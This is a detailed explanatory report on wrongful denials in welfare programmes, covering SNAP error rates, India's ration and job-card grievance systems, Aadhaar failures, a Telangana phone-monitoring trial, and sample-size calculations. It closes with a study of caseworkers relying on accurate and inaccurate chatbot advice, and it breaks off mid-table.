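USDA (2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in errors. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that overpayments were 9.28% of benefits and underpayments were 1.33%. The rate excludes households that a state wrongly turns away, because they receive no payment.

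The case and procedural error rate (CAPER) includes wrongful denials. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts it at 43.81% for fiscal year 2024. The North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026) gives 38.34% for 2025 and 36.38% for October 2025 to March 2026, with the latter figure based on states' own reviews.

These figures include cases where the state was right to deny the benefit but sent an unclear or late notice. They therefore don't show that states wrongly reject two in every five people they turn away, which is roughly how FRAC (2026) reads them. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 2023 rate of 44.5%. Reviewers lacked enough information in 2% of cases, and the decision itself was inaccurate in another 17%, which is still a large share, at about one denial or closure in six.

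Procedural faults can also make a state's error rate change sharply. From one October-to-March period to the next, Oklahoma's rate fell from 69.74% to 17.96%, while Ohio's rose from 34.15% to 69.01%. Caseworkers' judgment probably didn't change that much in a year, but a faulty standard letter could put an error in nearly every case until someone rewrote it.

### Only payment errors carry the large penalties

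Under a law that Congress passed in July 2025, most states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits for the first time, starting in October 2027. Their share depends on the payment error rate:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

States with payment error rates at or above 13.33% get a temporary delay. An older financial penalty also depends on payment errors, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that wrongful denials carry no comparable penalty. States with a CAPER above the national average have had to write corrective plans, but Congress abolished the bonuses for low rates in 2018, according to FRAC.

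A state near one of these thresholds could save a great deal by discouraging a few households whose benefits are hard to calculate. Take an imaginary state that issues $1 billion a year and gets $81 million of it wrong, a rate of 8.1%. It would owe 10%, or $100 million. Now suppose it demands so much paperwork that households with irregular earnings, who receive $20 million between them, drop out. If $4 million of the errors were in their cases, the new rate is

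($81 million − $4 million) ÷ ($1,000 million − $20 million) = 7.86%

The state now owes 5% of $980 million, or $49 million. It has saved $51 million by cutting off households that received $20 million in benefits, and most of them may have been eligible.

Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that New Jersey could still owe about $100 million, even after cutting its payment error rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year. They report that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible people to get benefits. SNAP participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the law passed, but wrongful denials can't explain all of the fall because the law also cut eligibility.

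The national CAPER fell over part of the same period, but the number of wrongful denials can rise even when the rate falls. If a state doubles the number of people it turns away and its rate of wrongful denials falls from 17% to 12%, it still wrongly denies about 40% more people. The rate also misses some wrongful denials. FRAC points out that when an applicant cannot get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper denial for "failure to complete interview". Indiana's overloaded call centres could have produced many such cases. The file would show only that the applicant missed the interview, so a reviewer would have to ask the applicant to learn that nobody had answered the phone.

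## What happens when people complain

Applicants whose calls go unanswered can still complain in principle, because most benefit programmes have a grievance channel, such as a helpline, a district officer or a tribunal. Officials often cite this channel as the safeguard against wrongful denials, but it only helps people who complete the whole process.

### Seven steps to getting a benefit back

Someone who has wrongly lost a benefit has to:

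1. learn that there has been a decision
2. recognise it as an error
3. find out who is responsible
4. reach that person or office
5. get the complaint recorded
6. have somebody decide it
7. receive what they missed in the meantime

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an office wrongly closes 1,000 cases, 10% of those people complain, and the office corrects half of the cases they complain about:

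1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50

The other 950 closures stand. An official who sees only the complaints knows of 100 cases and can truthfully report that the office fixed half of them. Even if the office got every complaint right, 900 wrongful closures would remain. To correct more of them, it would have to look for similar cases itself, as US states did when they searched their records for children wrongly dropped from Medicaid, or get more people to complain.

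Many people drop out at the first two steps. Officials in Jharkhand cancelled ration cards without telling the families. People who know they have missed a benefit may not think they were wronged. IndiaSpend's *In India's Second Poorest State, Govt Efforts To Curb Hunger Are Failing* (2019) describes a national survey by the advisory group Dalberg, which found that people who went months without a service did not see this as "denial" if they got it in the end. Many believed the government meant well and would eventually fix the problem. Of the people excluded because of Aadhaar problems, 67% said they were satisfied with Aadhaar.

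The middle steps cost money. Bhagiya Birjia, a farm labourer in Jharkhand, shares her grain with her brother's family of seven, who have no ration cards because none of them has an Aadhaar number. She told IndiaSpend that she had gone to local officials many times, but that they refused to enrol the family and called them outsiders. The alternative is the district headquarters, more than 120 km away. The bus costs 80 rupees per person, and agents and officials ask for another 300 to 400 rupees per person for an enrolment that should be free. For seven people that comes to between 2,660 and 3,360 rupees, while Birjia earns about 2,000 rupees a month.

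### Who is responsible for a refused ration?

A customer whose fingerprint fails at the shop could reasonably blame any of four parties.

| | Main job | What it does about a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar authority | Reports whether an identity matches | Works with the ministry that runs the scheme |
| Central food ministry | Delivers grain to depots in each state | Forwards the complaint to the state |
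| State government | Takes the grain from the depots and ensures that people get it | Assigns the complaint to a district officer |
| Ration dealer | Checks identity and hands out the grain | Should check identity by hand if the fingerprint fails |

The law divides the work between the centre and the states, as the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution told Parliament. This is sensible for moving grain, but it means the central ministry depends on the states to learn what went wrong. In 2016 the ministry told Parliament that it sent complaints to the states for inquiry and that no state had reported a death from starvation, though a state that did so would have been reporting its own failure. Complaints about leakage and irregularities still go to the states, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*.

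The Aadhaar authority keeps no information about why an organisation checked someone's identity, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). This is good for privacy, because a central record of every purpose would reveal a great deal about people's lives. But it means the authority cannot tell from its own records whether a failed scan left someone without a month's food.

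In August 2025 the member of Parliament A. Raja asked the Ministry of Electronics and IT whether it had received complaints about biometric checks, and whether anyone had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries had lost benefits because of them. The ministry's reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), gave no number of complaints and mentioned no survey. It listed other ways to authenticate, such as a face scan or a texted code, and pointed out that the law requires each organisation using Aadhaar to tell people about alternatives.

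### The PDS grievance system

The National Food Security Act of 2013 requires every state to have a grievance system for people who do not get their grain. The Maharashtra Food, Civil Supplies and Consumer Protection Department's *Grievance Redressal Mechanism* describes the three parts of that state's system: a grievance officer in each district, a state food commission and telephone helplines. Commissions hear appeals against the district officers' decisions. The Jharkhand State Food Commission can also open an inquiry on its own initiative, so it could act for families who never complain.

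According to the West Bengal Food and Supplies Department (2025), its online helpdesk portal assigns each complaint to the district grievance officer, who forwards it to a local food official or inspector. That official reports back on what they have done, and the grievance officer verifies the report and closes the complaint. Sending complaints to local staff makes sense because they can visit the shop, but the inspector is the wrong person to handle a complaint if they made the mistake or have an arrangement with the dealer. Whether a false report is caught then depends on how the grievance officer verifies it. Reading the report carefully would not reveal a false claim that the family got its grain, but phoning the family probably would.

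India's national auditor, the CAG, examined whether these bodies worked in their early years. Chhattisgarh, often praised for its ration system, received 7,170 complaints between 2010–11 and 2014–15, according to the CAG's *Grievance Redressal Mechanism and Monitoring*. Of these, 1,218 (17%) had been pending for three months to five years. A family entitled to 25 kg a month would lose 75 kg during even the shortest of those delays. Chhattisgarh had named its district heads as grievance officers but had not issued rules for how they should work. Another state set up its food commission in January 2014 but created no posts for support staff until April 2015, so the commission wasn't functioning.

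Those figures are more than a decade old, and officials have since mostly reported that the channels exist. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution (2025) told Parliament that every state had an online grievance facility or a toll-free number. It would be more useful to know how many callers got through, how many had lost rations and how many of those got them back.

### How officials were supposed to delete job cards

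The rural jobs programme adopted a stronger procedure, which puts most of the work on officials rather than on the worker. Campaigners had pressed for one after mass deletions in 2022–23, and the Ministry of Rural Development issued it on 24 January 2025. According to LibTech India's *MGNREGA Worker Reductions During the Aadhaar e-KYC Rollout* (2025), it requires officials to:

- delete workers only on listed grounds, such as permanent migration, a duplicate card, forged documents or the death of everyone in the household
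- publish a draft list at least 30 days ahead in places such as the ration shop and the post office, and notify workers by text or voice call
- accept objections for 30 days and acknowledge them in writing
- read the list out at a village assembly, which has to approve the deletions
- allow appeals for 90 days

A worker would therefore learn of the decision before it took effect, hear the reason, and know where to object. Neighbours at the assembly could also speak up for someone who was away.

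On 26 September that year, the ministry told all states to have every worker complete e-KYC by 31 October. In an article for The Wire (2025), Venkateswarlu Kuruva and Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India calculate that the deletion procedure takes at least 45 to 60 days, so officials couldn't complete it within the 31-day e-KYC drive. LibTech India's field teams visited several districts of Andhra Pradesh and found that officials had not displayed lists or consulted village assemblies.

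The short deadline does not fully explain this. Unfinished e-KYC was not a permitted ground for deletion, so officials could have left these workers on the roll and marked their e-KYC as pending. LibTech India argues that they had a reason to delete them instead, because supervisors were tracking completion rates daily and deleting a worker with unfinished e-KYC raised the rate.

The effect could have been large. Andhra Pradesh had 12.47 million registered workers on 8 October and 11.05 million on 19 November, when 79% had completed e-KYC. That is 8.73 million people. If nobody who had left the roll had completed it, the rate without the removals would have been

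8.73 ÷ 12.47 = 0.70

or 70%. The removals would then have added nine percentage points without a single extra worker passing the check. This shows that officials had an incentive, not that they acted on it, and LibTech India accepts that some of the removals were legitimate.

Many workers would have lost work even if officials had followed the procedure perfectly. From 1 November, supervisors could no longer record attendance for anyone whose e-KYC was incomplete. The procedure let workers contest deletion, but this lockout could happen without deletion, so it required no notice or hearing. Kuruva and Buddha describe Narappa, a worker from Andhra Pradesh who was picking cotton in a neighbouring state when the drive began. When asked whether he had completed e-KYC, he said he didn't know and couldn't go back. He would not have seen a list on the post office wall at home, but a phone call might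 have reached him.

The Wire reports that the ministry called e-KYC "facilitative", described updating job cards as routine and said the states are responsible for deletions. Kuruva and Buddha reply that the ministry's own circulars made e-KYC compulsory and tied it to attendance. The ministry is partly right about the states, since most of them ran the same drive and removed far fewer workers. But the ministry set the deadline and the attendance rule, and a state official could not have waived either for Narappa.

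### Santoshi Kumari's ration card

Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died in 2017 after officials cancelled her family's ration card. She became the best-known victim of these cancellations, and reporters and activists documented her family's case in enough detail to trace it through most of the seven steps.

Her mother, Koyli Devi, supported the family by selling firewood and doing odd jobs. The district's deputy commissioner, Manjunath Bhajantri, told The Indian Express that the ration dealer had repeatedly reminded the family to link their Aadhaar numbers and had stopped their grain in February. The chief secretary's order against unlinked cards followed in late March. The state's food minister, Saryu Rai, said the deletion took place on 22 July (Bhardwaj, 2017, *Jharkhand minister admits Simdega girl’s death ‘a big failure of the government’*).

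Koyli Devi said the family had gone to the shop, about 5 km away, and learned that their names were not on the list. They did not go back. Her Aadhaar number dated from 2013, so she already had what she needed to fix the problem. She and her elder daughter both said they had not complained to anyone.

Activists from the village complained for them, raising the cancelled cards at a public hearing on 21 August, Scroll reported. On 1 September a written complaint went to the district supply officer, with a copy of Koyli Devi's Aadhaar card and a request for a new ration card. Santoshi died on 28 September. The new card arrived about two weeks later, and block officials blamed the delay on an online portal that had not been working.

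Bhajantri said that the family "did not complain or approach anyone", which agrees with what Koyli Devi said. But if the activists' account is right, the district had received a written complaint about her card nearly four weeks before her daughter died. During those weeks, on 7 September, the state's food secretary announced that Jharkhand had linked every ration card to Aadhaar and removed 1.16 million people with fake or duplicate cards.

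Accounts of the death conflict. Koyli Devi said that her daughter had not been ill and had gone eight days without food. The Quint reported that a three-member government team, formed on 6 October, concluded that she had died of malaria. Narayan Singh, a local medical practitioner, said he had tested her with a kit two days before she died, found malaria and given her medicine. Some neighbours also blamed malaria. The Caravan's *Despite the constitution of a panel to probe deaths, Jharkhand’s hunger crisis* reports that Bhajantri posted a video of neighbours and a doctor supporting this account, but that the video did not include an interview with Koyli Devi.

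Malaria would not rule out hunger as a cause of death, because a badly nourished child is less likely to survive an infection. The evidence about the ration card is much clearer. Rai and Bhajantri both accepted that the family had lost its rations, and nobody showed that the family had been ineligible.

Nobody accepted responsibility for the cancellation order. Rai told Bhardwaj that he had written to his own department on 5 April asking on what basis officials had issued it, and had received no reply. He also said the chief minister denied giving any such order. Bhajantri said there had been clear instructions never to stop anyone's rations, and that the state had suspended the dealer's licence and taken action against a block official. The head of the Aadhaar authority, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, said that Aadhaar was not the reason for the denial, since the family had Aadhaar numbers, and that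 the state should punish whoever was responsible (The Times of India's *UIDAI* (2017)). The family did have Aadhaar numbers, but they were not linked to its ration card.

Firstpost reported that the chief minister announced 50,000 rupees for the family. Koyli Devi later took the wider issue to the Supreme Court, which called the reported cancellation of about 30 million ration cards "too serious" and asked the central government and all the states to respond, according to The Hindu's *SC terms cancellation of 3 crore ration cards as serious*.

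### Who knows about the fallback?

India's Aadhaar Act of 2016 already contains a general rule that nobody should lose a benefit because an Aadhaar check fails. Less than four weeks after Santoshi's death, the Aadhaar authority also issued a circular on handling exceptions, which it later told government departments they must follow (Oneindia's *No essential service can be denied for want of Aadhaar*).

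Six months after that circular, Shakila Bibi began missing rations in another part of Jharkhand. The device did not accept her thumbprint, and the dealer kept telling her to come back later. When she returned the next month, he would say she could no longer claim the previous month's grain. IndiaSpend reports that she missed eight months' rations and fed her four children on what was left of the family's own rice.

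She learned of the rule only when she went to Kalamuddin Ansari, a member of the district legal services authority who lived in her village. He told her that the dealer should have checked her identity by hand, written her name in a register and given her the grain. Her rations took at least two months to resume after the complaint, this time with a texted code. By late 2019 nobody had taken action against the dealer.

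On 14 October 2026 the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment issued a notification about a scholarship for schoolchildren under the PM CARES for Children programme. According to Jagran Josh's *PM CARES for Children Scholarship* (2026), it makes Aadhaar compulsory but forbids officials to refuse a child just because the child has no Aadhaar number or the check fails. A child without a number can instead show an enrolment slip, proof of age and a document showing who their parent or guardian is. Adults can use a voter card, ration card or driving licence along with the slip. The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026) gives the same account.

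Some newspapers gave a very different impression. Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026), whose Hindi title promises scheme benefits even without Aadhaar, described a notification from the same ministry on the same day as a relief for the general public, including people whose rations or pensions stop when a machine cannot read their fingerprints. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) also presented it as a general rule. If a customer reads this and takes her voter card to the ration shop, the dealer could correctly tell her that the scholarship notification does not cover rations, and she would go home without knowing that the Aadhaar Act protects her anyway.

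Announcing the fallback separately for each scheme makes this confusion more likely. A week later, Patrika's *Aadhaar Authentication Rules* (2026) reported a similar clause for another scholarship. In Delhi, the government told the power department to publicise widely that the electricity subsidy now required Aadhaar (Hindustan Times' *Aadhaar proof mandatory for Delhi power subsidy beneficiaries* (2026)). If people with worn fingerprints hear only about the requirement, some may not apply. The following month, Delhi made Aadhaar checks voluntary on a new data platform for citizen services and required its IT department to tell people about the alternatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026).

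The dealer or clerk is usually the person best placed to mention a fallback when someone needs it, but in Shakila Bibi's case, the dealer could gain from keeping quiet. A notice at the shop, or a message on the device after a failed scan, would be a cheap way to tell people about the fallback without relying on the dealer.

### What has helped people get benefits back

Shakila Bibi's complaint eventually worked, and it may have helped a neighbour too. Halima Ansari had gone nine months without rations for the same reason, and the dealer restarted hers a few days after Shakila's. Both women benefited because somebody in the village knew the rules and was willing to confront the dealer. Such people are an important part of a grievance system, but a state can't count on every village having one.

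Social audits attempt something similar in an organised way. Auditors and residents compare official records with what people received, then discuss the results at a public meeting. Nobody has to file a complaint first, and a family can learn at the meeting that the records show grain it never got. Drèze and colleagues list social audits, wider coverage, computerised records and better public knowledge of entitlements among the reforms that reduced both corruption and exclusion in India's ration system. In Jharkhand, leakage fell from an estimated 80–85% in the early and mid-2000s to about 20% by early 2017. Because these reforms overlapped, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the audits.

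Complaints have also worked quickly when powerful people made them. Protests by dealers as well as customers helped end Jharkhand's first attempt at reconciliation within four months. Dealers were organised, knew exactly what they had lost, and dealt with the food department every month, advantages that a widow whose fingerprints fail usually lacks.

### Why complaint totals mislead

Between 2020 and 2025, India's national complaints portal received more than 12 million grievances about government departments, according to ThePrint's *Over 1.2 cr public grievance complaints received on CPGRAMS portal during 2020-25* (2025). The total covers every kind of problem with every department, so it cannot show how often people wrongly lose benefits. A count limited to wrongful denials would also mislead, because the number of complaints depends on how easy it is to complain.

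Imagine two districts. One wrongly cancels 1,000 ration cards and tells nobody, and 2% of the families complain. The other wrongly cancels 200, sends each family a letter with a phone number, and 30% complain:

- first district: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 complaints
- second district: 200 × 0.30 = 60 complaints

The second district makes a fifth as many errors but gets three times as many complaints. If a minister ranked districts by complaints, the second could improve its rank most easily by no longer sending the letters.

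Counting closed complaints can overstate how many problems were solved. An official could have closed Shakila Bibi's complaint after telling the dealer to follow the rules, while she was still going without grain. Even after her rations resumed, she wasn't compensated for the eight months she had missed. Halima Ansari's case looked solved for about two months, until her husband, a truck driver, left for work with the family's only phone. Without it she couldn't receive the texted code, and the dealer ignored her explanation. An office would have to contact people again a few months later to find such cases. It would also have to record whether they got the missed grain or money, since officials can restore a benefit without paying arrears, as they did with Bhoja Mahto's pension.

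The central government is now trying to contact people before they complain. Its AI platform, ASHA, makes automated calls to about 2 million beneficiaries a month to ask about ration distribution, Millennium Post reports. Calling each of the 205 million ration cards once would take more than eight years, but a well-chosen random sample could reveal a common problem within weeks. Whom the department calls matters more than how many calls it makes, because if it calls only people on the current list, it will miss everyone it has wrongly deleted. To reach them, it would need to keep the numbers of people it deletes and call them too.

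## What a trial of phone calls to recipients found

An office that phones benefit recipients can learn about missing payments without waiting for a complaint. The World Bank's *Testing the impact of phone calls on service delivery in India* describes an Indian programme that replaced wheat handouts with bank deposits. According to the records, almost every transfer had gone through, but about 30% of recipients told researchers that they had not received the money.

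Three of the economists who ran the Jharkhand trial worked with Jeffrey Weaver to test such calls across the whole state of Telangana. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes their study of a payment to 5.7 million farmers there.

### Cheques for farmers

In May 2018 Telangana began paying every registered landholder 4,000 rupees (about $55) per acre, so that farmers could buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. The state did not have their bank details, so it printed cheques worth about $0.9 billion. The agricultural officer for each subdistrict handed out the cheques at one meeting per village. A farmer who missed the meeting had to collect the cheque from the subdistrict office, with signed approval from two officials.

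The state randomly chose 122 of its 498 agricultural officers and told them that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers. The callers would ask whether and when each farmer had received the cheque, and whether anybody had demanded a bribe. The officers and their superiors would then see a report.

The researchers measured the effect with bank records of every cheque, which also covered farmers without phones. The officers' own records were much less reliable. Muralidharan and colleagues report in an online appendix that about 700,000 cheques had a distribution date but were also recorded as never distributed.

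In the comparison areas, 83% of farmers eventually cashed their cheques. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher where officers expected calls, which means about 17,800 fewer farmers went unpaid, a reduction of 7.8%. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.6 points, so the lasting effect could be very small. The effect on payment before the monsoon was larger, at 2.4 points on a base of 69%.

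Officials were not to blame for every farmer who went unpaid. A farmer with a tenth of an acre was due about 400 rupees, which might not cover the cost of collecting it.

The calls in the monitored areas cost about $36,000 and led to roughly $1 million in additional payments:

$36,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = $0.036

The calls cost 3.6 US cents for each additional dollar that farmers ever received. The money would otherwise have stayed with the state, so the researchers also calculated what society gained by moving it. They assumed a farmer could earn or save 25% a year on the money and the government only 5%. With those rates, the benefits were about four times the cost.

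### Officers improved before the first call

The gap between the two groups of areas peaked on 25 May, four days before the call centre started phoning farmers. The reports reached officers in July, when farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would cash. Officers had not yet learned anything from the calls when the gap peaked, so they must have worked harder because they expected someone to check.

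The gap later narrowed as farmers in the comparison areas went to the offices to collect their cheques. Monitoring therefore spared some farmers a trip, even if they would have been paid without it.

The officers in Telangana seem to have had some effort to spare, since they did better without extra staff or information. That does not fit very well with the common explanation that payments in India are late because officials mean well but are overwhelmed. An article on VoxDev, a site about development economics, describes this explanation and another, that officials allow delays because they profit from them. The second does not fit very well either, because only 2% of the farmers reached by phone reported paying a bribe. The researchers found no sign that officers neglected their other main task, testing farmers' soil, though they could not check everything else.

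The effect might have been larger if all the monitored officers had known that the scheme was running in their area. Only 28% of those who answered a survey were sure that it was, although some may have pretended not to know in order to excuse poor results.

### Which farmers gained

| Farmers | Eventually cashed the cheque in comparison areas | Effect of monitoring, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
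| Smallest quarter of landholdings | 68% | +2.2 |
| Second quarter | 85% | +1.4 |
| Third quarter | 88% | +1.1 |
| Largest quarter | 89% | +0.7 |
| No listed phone number | 72% | +0.9 |
| Listed phone number | 90% | +1.3 |

Farmers with the least land seem to have gained most from the calls. The calls sped up payments for everyone at first, but larger landowners in the comparison areas later caught up, perhaps because they had better connections and more money at stake.

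Farmers without a listed number clearly got their money sooner, but it is less certain that monitoring made them more likely to be paid at all. The share ever paid rose by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +3, so the trial can't rule out that monitoring had no effect on that measure. Some summaries suggest more certainty than this. *Using Cell Phones to Monitor the Delivery of Government Payments*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports that these farmers saw equal improvements. Officials may also be more likely to favour people with phones in other settings. An officer handing out cheques at a village meeting has little reason to skip farmers without phones, but a ration dealer serves customers one at a time and often knows who could receive a call.

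Farmers without a listed number were 39% of the total, and 28% of them never cashed their cheques, compared with 10% of the others. Their share of all unpaid farmers was therefore

(0.39 × 0.28) ÷ (0.39 × 0.28 + 0.61 × 0.10) = 0.64

Nearly two-thirds of the unpaid farmers could not have received a call. Even a perfectly accurate phone survey would have found 10% of farmers unpaid when the true figure was 17%. A state could correct for this by visiting a small random sample of people who have no number on file.

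Even when the call centre had a farmer's number, it often did not get a full interview. It tried up to six times to reach each of 46,263 farmers and completed interviews with 47.8% of them. Another 24% started an interview but did not finish, 10% declined, and the rest could not be reached, for example because the number no longer worked.

### 300 calls per area

The state also wanted to know which officers were performing badly. For each pair of officers in the same district, Muralidharan and colleagues checked whether the ranking based on calls matched the ranking based on bank records. The rankings differed for 31% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of this disagreement came from the small number of calls. With about 300 calls per subdistrict, sampling error would put only 10% of pairs in the wrong order. But other differences between the phone and bank data accounted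 for 9 percentage points of the original disagreement, and more calls would not remove those.

Of the officers in the worst fifth according to the calls, fewer than half were also in the worst fifth according to the bank. The researchers conclude that a state could use the calls to decide which officers to push for more effort, but not to suspend or promote anyone based on one round of data.

The trial's calls cost about $3.40 per completed interview. At that rate, a larger round with 300 completed interviews in each of Telangana's 548 subdistricts would cost about $560,000, or less than 0.1% of the money being paid out.

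### How many households to sample

Detecting whether a new check is stopping people from getting benefits takes a different calculation. Suppose that a share p₁ of households receives nothing without the check and p₂ receives nothing with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many households in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

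The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change. Jharkhand's fingerprint checks raised this share from about 15% to 17.4%. Detecting that takes

7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.174 × 0.826) ÷ 0.024² ≈ 3,700

households per group. Among households that still had no linked Aadhaar number when the checks began, the rise was very roughly 40 points. If it was from 26% to 67%, the formula gives

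7.84 × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.41² ≈ 20

The sample can be this small because the formula divides by the square of the difference, and this difference is about 17 times larger. The formula slightly underestimates the sample needed for such small groups, so 30 households per group would be safer. Even if the true rise were only 20 points, fewer than 90 would be enough.

Jharkhand's officials already had a list of cards without linked numbers. Before extending the checks to the rest of the state, they could have sent surveyors to a few dozen of these households in areas with the new devices and a few dozen in areas still without them. Visits would have been better than calls because these households were poorer and probably less likely to have phones.

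The formula ignores clustering, the similarity between customers of the same shop. If surveyors interview m households per shop and the correlation between their experiences is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten households per shop and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 3,700 becomes about 7,000. This is one advantage of phone calls. A surveyor who has travelled to a village will want to interview several families there, but a call centre can just as easily phone one customer from each of several thousand shops. (Neighbouring shops can still share a problem, such as a network failure, so some clustering remains.)

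A sample of high-risk groups can only find harm where somebody thought to look. An office should therefore call some people at random from the whole list as well, and weight the results so that the high-risk groups do not distort the total. Suppose that people living alone make up 10% of a list but half of an office's calls, and that 30% of them report receiving nothing, compared with 10% of everyone else. The plain average of the calls is 20%, but the correct estimate is

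0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 10% = 12%

### Checking 150 denials

An office can also take a random sample of the people it has turned away, as US food assistance auditors do. If 2% of denials are wrong, the chance that 150 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the programme, so 150 checks work about as well for a million denials as for ten thousand. If all 150 denials checked are correct, the office can be fairly confident that its error rate is below about 2%, though that could still be 20,000 people out of a million.

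This figure assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If half of the wrongful denials look correct in the file, the chance of finding one falls to 78%. Phoning the person would catch some of these errors, such as a denial for a "missed interview" when the applicant had called the office and no one answered.

The sample has to include people who are no longer on the list. South First's *Andhra CM Chandrababu Naidu admits public dissatisfaction* reports that Andhra Pradesh's chief minister cited 92% approval for the distribution of pensions, presumably from people who still receive one. According to LibTech India (2026), pensioners removed from the state's rolls appear to have no clear local way to challenge the decision and get a reasoned answer. In May 2026 the state's High Court ordered officials to restore five people's pensions and pay their arrears. The court noted that some notices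 seemed to have been issued before the complaint that supposedly prompted them. A reviewer reading a random sample of cancellations could have spotted dates like that without a lawsuit.

### Officials who coach recipients

Officials can improve their results in phone surveys by serving people better or by coaching them on what to say. The Telangana trial found little sign of coaching. Among the farmers interviewed, 75.5% said they had cashed their cheques, and bank records showed that 73.6% had. But the officers' pay and postings did not formally depend on the results.

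Andhra Pradesh has since put more pressure on its officials. The Federal's *Does Andhra's ‘Satisfaction Levels’ model truly capture ground reality?* reports that the state tracks public satisfaction through automated calls and puts it at 74%, a figure critics doubt. Deccan Chronicle's *Memos issued to hospital superintendents for poor services* reports that the health minister summoned hospital heads from districts where only about 70% of responses were positive. The chief minister had reportedly told officials not to let positive feedback fall below 80%. A hospital head just below 80% could reach it by coaching a few patients. The state could check for coaching by comparing some of the answers with records the hospital doesn't control, or by interviewing patients in person.

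Asking people what they received is also more useful than asking whether they are satisfied. In Telangana, 93% of the farmers interviewed were satisfied with the scheme, although about a quarter had not yet cashed a cheque. An automated survey in Andhra Pradesh asked pregnant women and new mothers whether they had received their take-home rations, and 85.2% confirmed they had, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nutritional Supply*. Officials can follow up with the roughly 15% who did not.

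Calls can also test whether an office resolved a complaint. The Wire's *Too many delays, false closures* reports that the Andhra Pradesh government commissioned a survey of people whose complaints officials had marked as resolved, and only 22% of the 15,953 who responded were satisfied. Some of the others may have disliked a correct answer, but the result is a good reason to reopen a sample of those files. IANS's *AI-powered PGRS makes grievance redressal process citizen-friendly, says Andhra govt* (2026) reports that the state's new AI complaints system will collect such feedback automatically.

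Telangana's call centre tried automated calls in 2018 but dropped them because they often recorded answers wrongly. Speech systems have improved enormously since then, so the central government's ASHA platform may do much better. The government could check the platform's accuracy by having a person call back a few hundred of the same people.

### Would it work for rations?

The farmers' payment was unusually simple because anyone in the land registry qualified and the officers only had to deliver a cheque. A farmer knows whether the cheque arrived, but someone refused food assistance may not know whether the refusal was correct. Calls therefore work better for finding benefits that never arrived than for finding mistaken eligibility decisions, since somebody still has to check those decisions against the rules.

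The trial also covered a single round of payments, and the effect could shrink or grow in later rounds. Officers may stop worrying about bad reports once they see that nothing happens after one, but reports that arrive in time could help them find the villages they have missed.

Evidence on phone monitoring elsewhere is limited. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a trial in Niger in which a charity monitored adult education by phone in 134 villages and learning improved. J-PAL reports that Delhi's government used phone monitoring to track its clinics and then its Covid-19 relief in 2020, but does not say whether services improved as a result. An earlier project in Uttar Pradesh monitored ration supplies by text message. *Plugging PDS Pilferage* (2014) reports that users were enthusiastic but the project did not work well.

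The most relevant test would be in ration shops, where customers collect rations every month. Calls could be especially useful there because a customer can report receiving 20 kg when the shop's device has recorded 25. J-PAL's researchers were preparing an evaluation with the government of Odisha, due to begin in 2022, but J-PAL's summary gives no results.

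## How human reviewers and AI systems perform in benefit offices

Benefit offices are starting to use AI to suggest how eligibility rules apply, and caseworkers check the suggestions. This protects claimants only if caseworkers can tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP (US food assistance) but do not decide applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. The researchers based the questions on errors that SNAP audits commonly find. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An elderly client could, but a younger client without a disability could not.

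A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and fixed how many were wrong, from none to 21 out of 45, so the results do not depend on how good chatbots were in 2025.

Caseworkers on their own got 49% of the answers right. With the least accurate chatbots (53–73% right) they got 57%, and with the most accurate (96–100% right) they got 76%. Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, but caseworkers with nearly perfect advice still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

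Wrong suggestions from the chatbot made caseworkers perform much worse. The table covers the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of suggestions that must be right for caseworkers to do as well with the chatbot as without it.

| Questions | Correct alone | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
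|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
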